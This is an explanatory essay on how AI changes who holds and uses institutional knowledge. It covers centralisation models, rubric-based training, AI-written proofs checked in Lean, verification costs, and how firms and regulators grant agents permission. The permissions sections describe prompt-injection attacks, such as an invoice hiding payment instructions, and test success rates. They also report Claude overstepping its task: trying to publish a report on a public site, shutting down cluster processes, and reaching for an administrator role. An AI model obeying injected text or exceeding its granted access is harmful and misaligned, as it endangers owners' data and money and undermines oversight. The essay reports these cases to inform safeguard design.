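### Who decides once the knowledge can move?

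Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI overcomes these difficulties and makes local knowledge transferable. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each café has equipment that is worthless without local knowledge, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Each person puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, and their bargaining position affects how much of the income they get. People try harder when they expect to keep more of what their effort produces.

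If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, she should own the equipment. She can then run the café alone if negotiations with headquarters fail, which gives her a stronger reason to learn about her customers. Headquarters gains nothing from owning equipment that it can't use without her. This is Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

Now suppose AI can copy the knowledge to headquarters. Let V be the extra income that a little more of the manager's effort would produce if she and headquarters worked together with just her café. Two numbers determine the outcome:

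- λ is how much more her effort is worth when headquarters coordinates both cafés. If it is worth half as much again, λ is 1.5.
- α is the share of V that she could achieve without headquarters.

Apart from a term that is the same either way, her incentive to make the effort is λV/6 if headquarters owns everything. If she owns her café, it is V/6 + αV/2. The fractions come from averaging her contribution over every order in which the three parties could join the business. Multiplying both expressions by 6 and dividing by V shows that central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when:

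λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns more, so central ownership is certainly better if this condition holds. If the manager could achieve only a tenth of V alone, the threshold is 1.3, and headquarters is the better owner when λ is 1.5. If she could achieve 40 per cent of V alone, the threshold rises to 2.2. Headquarters might still be the better owner when λ is below the threshold, but that isn't guaranteed.

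The condition assumes that headquarters can process all the information it receives. In an example with 100 cafés, where a manager could achieve a tenth of V alone, λ would have to exceed about 2.2 if headquarters could follow only 50 cafés. If AI let headquarters follow all 100, the threshold would fall to 1.1. AI therefore shifts control towards headquarters both by moving knowledge there and by letting headquarters use more of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

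Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out mathematically what follows if knowledge can be transferred, but not how much of it can be. Their historical examples mostly involve information that computers could record easily. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central system to forecast customer traffic and tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's headquarters used sales data from every shop to decide what each one should stock. Neither company needed to extract knowledge that managers couldn't put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge of rare situations and some human skills may be hard to transfer, but they expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

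In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that the knowledge could just as well move away from the centre. He argues that much of a franchise's local work is already written in a manual, while headquarters holds the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains. If AI gives a restaurant owner that expertise, she may no longer need the franchise. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it, and he expects AI to spread as widely as personal computers and mobile phones did.

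Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility, but think coordination will still favour the centre when the cafés depend heavily on one another. The kind of knowledge also matters. A restaurant owner can get general skill in forecasting demand from a public model, but she needs headquarters to share the terms her franchise has negotiated with its suppliers. Headquarters can often read what its branches record in its own systems. Goldfarb's argument is therefore stronger for general expertise, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's for a firm's private memory.

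Centralisation could also reduce the supply of new memory. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that it may weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills because, in their model, a manager who can't run the café alone has less to gain from learning what her neighbourhood wants. An AI that holds everything she knew last year would still depend on her, or on someone else who serves customers, to find out what has changed.

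## Does a general AI still need experts to tell it what is right?

An AI with all of a firm's files, and everything its staff remember, could still write a bad contract if it had no way to tell a good one from a bad one. Today, that often means asking someone who has negotiated a few hundred contracts. When experts give feedback during training, their judgements change the model itself, so one judgement can affect millions of later answers. Once the model is in use, an expert can correct a particular answer, but the model learns nothing lasting from the correction unless it has some form of continual learning. A developer could stop needing experts to train the model while its customers still needed them to correct its answers.

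### Turning an expert's criteria into a training signal

The simplest way to train on expertise is to have experts write answers for the model to imitate. Experts can also compare two answers and say which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, which gives each answer a score, r. The second model estimates the chance that an expert would prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)), so if A scores one point higher, the chance is 73 per cent. Developers can then use these scores to train the main model with no expert present.

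Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain. Suppose the sales director at the medical-equipment firm lists what she wants in a renewal letter to the hospital group:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Keeps the promised price freeze | 5 |
| Gives delivery dates | 2 |
| Explains how to return faulty goods | 2 |
| Fits on one page | 1 |

The model writes four drafts. A second language model scores them against the list at 9, 7, 4 and 4, an average of 6. In one common method, the training signal for each draft is its score minus the average, here +3, +1, −2 and −2. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make drafts like the first two more likely and drafts like the last two less likely.

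The director might spend half an hour writing a list that can be used to mark a hundred thousand drafts. But drafts get marks only for what she thought to include. If she didn't mention tone, a rude letter could get full marks, and a model that tries enough drafts may well produce one. A good model could probably have supplied the criterion about returns itself, but not the one about the price freeze.

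### How long it takes to find out

Fields differ greatly in how anyone learns whether an answer was right:

| How people check | Examples | Time to a result | What experts still add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | Proofs, code with tests | Seconds to days | Whether the test captures what people want |
| By waiting for the outcome | Drug trials, credit losses | Months to years | What to try first, and early warnings |
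| By judgement or a local standard | Strategy, legal advice | Often no final result | What counts as good |

A model practising on proofs can have thousands of attempts checked in a day. But a bank may have to wait five years to learn whether a five-year loan was sound, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A more intelligent model can't shorten the loan, though it may learn more from each default or notice trouble earlier.

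A company that follows one strategy doesn't see what another would have earned, so it can't tell even from the outcome which was better. Legal advice can be checked objectively only in part. A computer can confirm that a cited judgment exists, and a court may eventually rule on the argument, but whether the advice was too cautious depends on how much risk the client wanted to take. Code can be tested, but people still review much of what AI writes because tests don't cover everything they care about.

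### The October 2026 mathematics release

An AI needs experts least in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof once somebody has written it in a formal language such as Lean, which breaks the argument into steps small enough for software to test one by one. Writing proofs this way used to be slow work for specialists, and early in 2026 experts still did much of the checking. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and said correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

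On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. It also reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems, and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The published results therefore cover about 9 per cent of the problems the model was given.

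Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A company representative said about half of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

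Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the release, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Lean should catch a sign error that breaks an argument, so the withdrawn papers presumably had no complete Lean proof.

The best-known claim, that OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, has held up so far. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, places them all on the line down the middle. The model's weaker result excludes them only from the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Number theorists worked through the argument within two weeks. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann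 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The specialists who reviewed the proof broadly agree that it is correct, according to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026).

Experts contributed to this result before and after the model did its work. The proof relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech pioneered, and both have been working to understand it. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Dunn believes that a second manuscript, which proves a weaker bound, is correct. People had edited that manuscript for readability. But the Lean version greatly reduced what readers had to take on trust. Its statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so a sceptic can check that statement instead of a 199-page paper.

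Translation into Lean has also become much faster. Quanta Magazine reported that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks, published in May, was full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November the company said it could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages. It says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. Referees had presumably passed most of those papers, so software may already check validity more strictly than expert referees do.

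### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement in a file. But as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, it can't check whether that statement matches the famous problem it is meant to express. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

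A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the factored form equals −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof based on the correct roots. Somebody who checked only that the Lean code ran would have concluded that the false proof was sound.

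They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced the proof in September with a Lean version. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five, because the two use different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the code can't be used to confirm the paper's reasoning. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

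Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about translating every possible text, so it doesn't show that a good model would fail on ordinary papers, most of which were written to be understood.

A valid proof may also be of little use to a reader. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code and announced the next day that every step was valid. They will probably need months to understand the argument.

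Mathematicians had decided that this theorem was important long before Claude worked on it. A computer can generate any number of valid theorems that nobody wants. Leech and colleagues mention an AI-made list of the 500 most important open problems, and the October release includes claimed solutions to 90 of them. The ranking probably reflects what mathematicians have written about those problems, so it is weak evidence that AI can judge importance independently. But a theorem's use in other work is a sign of importance that doesn't depend on human opinion. Four other papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann result, so a model can build on a theorem before people have formed an opinion of it.

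### Two research questions without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents could use the open web, but they could not look up the answers because the papers were not public.

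Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. The literature reviews impressed them, but they gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

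The agents started with ideas close to the original authors' but abandoned them after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

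Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have marked them harshly. Harsh marking would not explain everything, since both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

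It isn't clear how much expert feedback would have helped, because no expert advised the agents while they were choosing a direction. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the AI reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. An expert could have told them on the third day which flaw mattered most, but a more capable agent might have seen this without help or made better use of the AI reviews.

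### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini and colleagues expect this difficulty to shape the whole economy. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. AI can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

Suppose a lawyer charges $400 to draft a contract and a colleague charges $100 to check it. Checking is 20 per cent of the total cost. If an AI drafts the same contract for $1 and the colleague still charges $100, checking is 99 per cent. A colleague who can check 1,500 contracts a year will still check only 1,500, even if the AI drafts a million.

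Catalini and colleagues predict that many firms will then release work without checking it, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm. They also expect a shortage of people who can check the work. Junior staff learn to judge contracts partly by drafting them, so firms that automate the drafting may train too few senior reviewers.

Records of past failures should become more valuable in such an economy. An AI could write ten thousand lending rules in an afternoon, and a bank could use its file of bad loans to help check which rules would have rejected the borrowers who defaulted. Every entry cost the bank money, so the file would be expensive to reproduce. Such records become less useful over time, though, and defaults from a period of low interest rates may be a poor guide to the next recession.

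The mathematics release fits half of this theory well. OpenAI's model produced results for perhaps a few hundred dollars each, and teams of specialists then spent weeks on a single one. But checking validity took less human work than before, because software did more of it. Catalini and colleagues assume that human biology limits verification, and in mathematics this now seems true of understanding a proof but not of checking it. Their theory is more convincing for fields without a good automatic test. They point out that the first popular AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that people could check in seconds. Models also had an enormous number of examples of each to learn from, so quick checking may not be the main reason for that success.

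Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. Even if Yudkowsky is right, his prediction covers only work with a definite test, so it gives little reason to expect less need for judgement in strategy or legal advice.

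### Models as markers

If a model could grade work as well as an expert, checking would no longer be scarce. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that a model could. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and the human experts agreed with its verdict and many of its reasons. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show that the tool could recognise good work. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

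Human experts also disagree with each other. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A model that agreed with one committee on three quarters of the submissions would therefore match it about as well as the other committee did. A model's low agreement with a panel of experts may partly reflect disagreement within the panel.

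Models seem to grade best when they can compare an answer with something definite. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the Navier–Stokes paper, it took under four minutes to find the line where the paper needed four extra derivatives and the Lean code needed five, though they had made the search much easier by telling it which lemma they suspected. In the polynomial experiment, the same model corrected a false proof that they had asked it to translate. A model that did this while grading might give a student credit for an argument the student never made.

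Catalini and colleagues mainly object that models may miss the same mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of contracts, and an AI checker misses one mistake in ten. If the checker's misses are random, 1 per cent of contracts go out with a mistake, and a second, independent checker reduces this to 0.1 per cent. But suppose half of the mistakes involve information that none of the models has, such as the price freeze. Every checker misses those, so at least 5 per cent of contracts go out with a mistake, however many checkers the firm adds.

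Using models from different companies would help only if they made different mistakes. The repeat run with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same failings as Claude Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence of a problem, because it comes from one run and models that share failings in doing research may not share them in grading it. Giving the checker information that the author lacked should help more. A model with the sales director's list of criteria would catch the broken promise even if it was otherwise identical to the model that wrote the letter.

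### Paying for expertise

AI developers pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and engineers to supply worked answers, ratings and criteria, often through companies such as Scale AI. Spending on this work could be high even if the need for each kind of expert were temporary. A developer can buy a worked tax return once and use it to train every later model, so demand for tax experts could fall sharply once models had learned the subject. Total spending might still rise as developers moved on to harder subjects. It would be better evidence of a lasting need if developers kept buying the same kind of judgement after their models had matched the people who supplied it.

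Mathematics is the nearest thing to such a test so far. Between February and November 2026, software took over much of the work of checking whether proofs were valid, but OpenAI still sought out experts. On 26 October it announced three more results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long some computations must take. A Lean version was available, but three specialists still agreed to coordinate the review, and two of them had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. The specialists asked how the field should credit people who check and explain AI's discoveries. OpenAI also withheld a 1,147-page physics proof while a committee of five physicists examined it, and it has promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI results.

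Part of this demand may pass too. Models may learn to write proofs that people can follow, and OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases. The need for experts to teach general professional skills also looks temporary for each skill, because many firms want the same one and a developer can train it into a model once. Firms may still need experts to set local standards. A hospital's lawyer may accept a clause this year and refuse it next year, and only she can say so. That could keep a few people busy at every firm, though probably far fewer than do the work today. The sales director might keep reading renewal letters even after the model wrote them better than she could, because her approval also commits the firm to the price.

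## Who grants an AI permission to act, and does more capability bring more permission?

The sales director's power to commit the medical-equipment firm to a price is only one layer of permission. There are three in all, and different people often control them:

- Technical means are the account, password or software interface through which an agent acts. An administrator usually sets them up.
- The owner's consent is agreement from whoever controls the system, the data or the money. An owner may let an agent read an account but not pay from it.
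- Legal authority is the power to produce a legal effect, such as binding a firm to a contract, prescribing a drug or moving a customer's money. Statutes, contracts and company rules determine who has it.

An agent can have one layer without the others. A hospital could willingly connect an agent to its prescribing software, yet the law might still allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. An agent can also have the technical means to act without consent, so a lack of permission does not always stop it. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems without authorisation.

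A more capable agent may find technical means of access that its owner overlooked, and a good record may persuade the owner to allow more. But its legal authority stays the same until someone with the power to change it does so.

### One payment from instruction to settlement

Suppose the firm wants an agent to pay a supplier's $8,000 invoice for pump parts. A cautious firm might arrange it like this:

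1. The finance director tells the agent to pay invoices from approved suppliers, up to $10,000 each. She can delegate this only if the company's own rules let her spend that much.
2. The agent compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note. An administrator has given it an account that can read these records but not change them.
3. The agent prepares the payment. Its credential for the bank works only for suppliers on a list, only up to the limit, and only until the end of the day. The agent can't edit the list.
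4. A member of the finance staff approves the payment, unless the director has decided in advance that small ones need no second approval.
5. The bank checks the credential, the limit and the balance, and looks for signs of fraud. It can refuse even though the firm has consented.
6. The bank sends the money. Once the payment has settled, the firm may need the supplier's cooperation to get it back.

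The agent has its own account because if it used the director's login, it could do everything she can, and the records would show her as the payer. A separate identity, like those on OpenAI's Frontier platform, also lets the firm cut off the agent's access without locking her out.

An AI agent has no money and isn't a legal person, so any loss falls on somebody else. If the agent pays the wrong supplier within its limits, the firm normally bears the loss, because it authorised the agent. It can try to recover the money from the recipient, or from the software company if their contract allows it. If a criminal steals the credential, who bears the loss depends largely on the bank's security. In the United States, a business customer generally bears it if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. The finance director therefore has good reason to keep the limits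 low, even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

### Limiting an agent to its task

Companies typically give an agent one fixed set of credentials that covers everything its role might ever need. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes issuing credentials for each task instead, after three checks:

1. A table lists the most that an agent working for a given department may ever have.
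2. A separate model reads the user's request and predicts which of those permissions the task needs.
3. A set of rules removes dangerous combinations.

The agent receives a permission only if all three checks allow it. In Noyan's invented company, an engineering agent asked to summarise a page of internal documentation can only read the documentation, although its department may use twelve other tools. The agent takes no part in the second check, because an agent under hostile control would invent reasons to get more access. The checking model must be more certain before it grants a risky permission, such as sending e-mail outside the company.

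The third check guards against what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three might read a web page containing hidden instructions and send the private data to whoever wrote them. So at Noyan's company, an agent that can read the database can't send external e-mail or make internet requests.

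Noyan has not yet trained the model for the second check or tried the whole system at a real firm, but preparing the data revealed a problem with the rules. A language model wrote 600 plausible requests for six departments without seeing the list of permissions. In 46 instances, a request needed a permission that the department was not allowed to have. Finance staff, for example, needed the issue tracker, which nobody had thought to give them. Changing the rules reduced the number to three. The company and its requests are fictional, but managers who write access rules from the top down could easily make the same mistake.

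The design also works poorly when an agent discovers partway through a task that it needs more access. An agent renewing the hospital contract might find a refund in the accounts and then need to read the complaints file, which the original request gave no reason to open. The firm could grant wider access at the start and lose some protection, or it could make the agent stop and ask. Narrow permissions can keep an agent from the institutional memory it needs, even when that memory is written down and the agent is capable enough to work out which records are relevant.

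### Why owners restrict a competent agent

An agent that is good at its job can still follow hostile instructions hidden in what it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, an invoice could contain an instruction to pay a different account. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic (2026) reports a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models when an automated check reviewed their actions. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.8 per cent with OpenAI's own automated review and 19 per cent without it.

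Even without the extra check, the attacks worked on the latest Claude models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so leading models differ widely in how well they resist. The result may be biased in Anthropic's favour, since Anthropic paid for the test and chose to publish it, and OpenAI has since updated its review system. But the attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have made them work better against Claude. Even no successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, and a real attacker can keep trying new wording.

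Agents can also leak secrets or destroy things with no attacker involved. Anthropic describes how Claude, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, looked for another way to finish the task and tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check stopped all three actions. A more capable agent might better understand why publishing the report was a bad idea, but it would also find more alternatives to try.

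How much an owner should let an agent do depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose an agent saves a firm $20 of staff time on each payment and sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. If staff can recover the money with $100 of work, mistakes cost the firm an average of one cent per payment. If each payment is $500,000 and the money can't be recovered, mistakes cost an average of $50 per payment, which is more than the agent saves. The firm would break even on these large payments at an error rate of 20/500,000, or one in 25,000, so an agent with a lower error rate could earn permission to make them.

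The firm would also need to know that the agent was reliable enough. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in 25,000 this way, the firm would need about 75,000 payments without a mistake, which would take about 21 years at 300 payments a month. A software company that pooled the records of thousands of customers could do it much sooner, and realistic simulations would help. But an agent can be reliable for a long time before anyone can show that it is, so permission tends to lag behind capability even when every owner is willing to grant it.

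### What users of Claude Code allow

Programmers offer some of the best evidence that people give an AI more permission as they gain experience with it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these requests about 20 per cent of the time, and people with 750 or more did so over 40 per cent of the time, according to jc-aiwiki's summary, *Measuring agent autonomy*.

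Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. The rate rose from 5 to about 9 per cent, which suggests that they had moved from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. The longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although a typical run still lasted about 45 seconds. This growth did not jump when new models came out, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle.

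Part of the increase may not reflect growing trust. Anthropic acknowledges that some people hadn't yet changed the default setting. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for individual and small-team plans. It reviews each action, allows the safe ones, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. In October the company announced that most other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's main argument was that approval had become a habit, since users approved 97 per cent of requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, because most requests are harmless. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they did push back when they had something substantial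 to judge.

Anthropic also tested human attention in a coding study, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Only six of the commands that testers refused got past the check, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to just 89.6 per cent. Testers also became less careful as sessions went on, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

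The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because agents that run without interruption get more use. Its data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in the automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day provides little protection.

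The new default gave Claude Code more freedom in ordinary work but also took away some permissions where a mistake would be hard to reverse. Nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written standing approvals for commands, and most of these were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. The automatic mode ignores the broad ones. It is also designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so users who want that must leave the mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

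### Utah's prescription pilots

Legal authority widens more slowly, because somebody has to change or suspend a rule. US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees.

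Under the first such agreement for medicine, the company Doctronic began using an AI in January 2026 to renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written. The AI may renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and side effects, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

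The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the agreement's three phases. At first, a doctor reviews every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, doctors review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and later they check only a random sample.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31 per cent of these referrals too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, the doctors wanted more information for about 6 that the AI would have renewed, and found it too cautious on about 9 others. The sample was small and the reviewers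 were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July. In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members had signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chairman said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. Utah refused, saying a licensed doctor was still checking each decision, but it later set up a working group with the board.

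Utah has since narrowed the pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list and made the second phase harder to reach. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 renewals in total, but now it needs 250 within each group of drugs before that group can advance. The stricter rule is sensible, since a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. But by the 3/n rule, even 250 renewals without a dangerous mistake would only show that the rate of such mistakes was below about 1.2 per cent.

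Meanwhile, the state has given another company's AI wider authority. On 5 October, Nolla Health began offering first-time acne prescriptions written by AI, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The AI may choose among eight creams and gels. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews them weekly, after they go out. After that, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent once a month. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own and that he doubted they could meet the standards for human doctors.

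Utah has kept people responsible throughout. Every prescription carries a licensed clinician's name, and each company must carry insurance or set aside its own funds for malpractice claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) waives only the rules it names, preserves patients' right to sue, and lets either side end the arrangement at any time. Early in the pilot, a scholar named Mello pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah now forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability.

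The pilots show that a company can earn permission through performance, but only for the task on which it has demonstrated that performance. Utah demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, so it started with prescription renewals and acne cream. Each grant covers one named company and one described product. A far more capable model from another developer would have no authority to renew prescriptions until its developer had applied and gone through the same process.

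Utah also cannot waive federal law. Some experts told the Associated Press that Doctronic's AI already does things the federal Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the agency for permission.

### Amazon against Perplexity

A user and the owner of a system may disagree about whether the user's AI agent can act on that system. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against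 unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while Amazon's case against it continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court held Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if users had given theirs. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to AI agents.

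The appeals court reasoned that the user, helped by the assistant, accesses Amazon's computers and that Perplexity does not. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's observation that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". On this view, the assistant is more like a tool the user operates than a separate party that needs its own permission.

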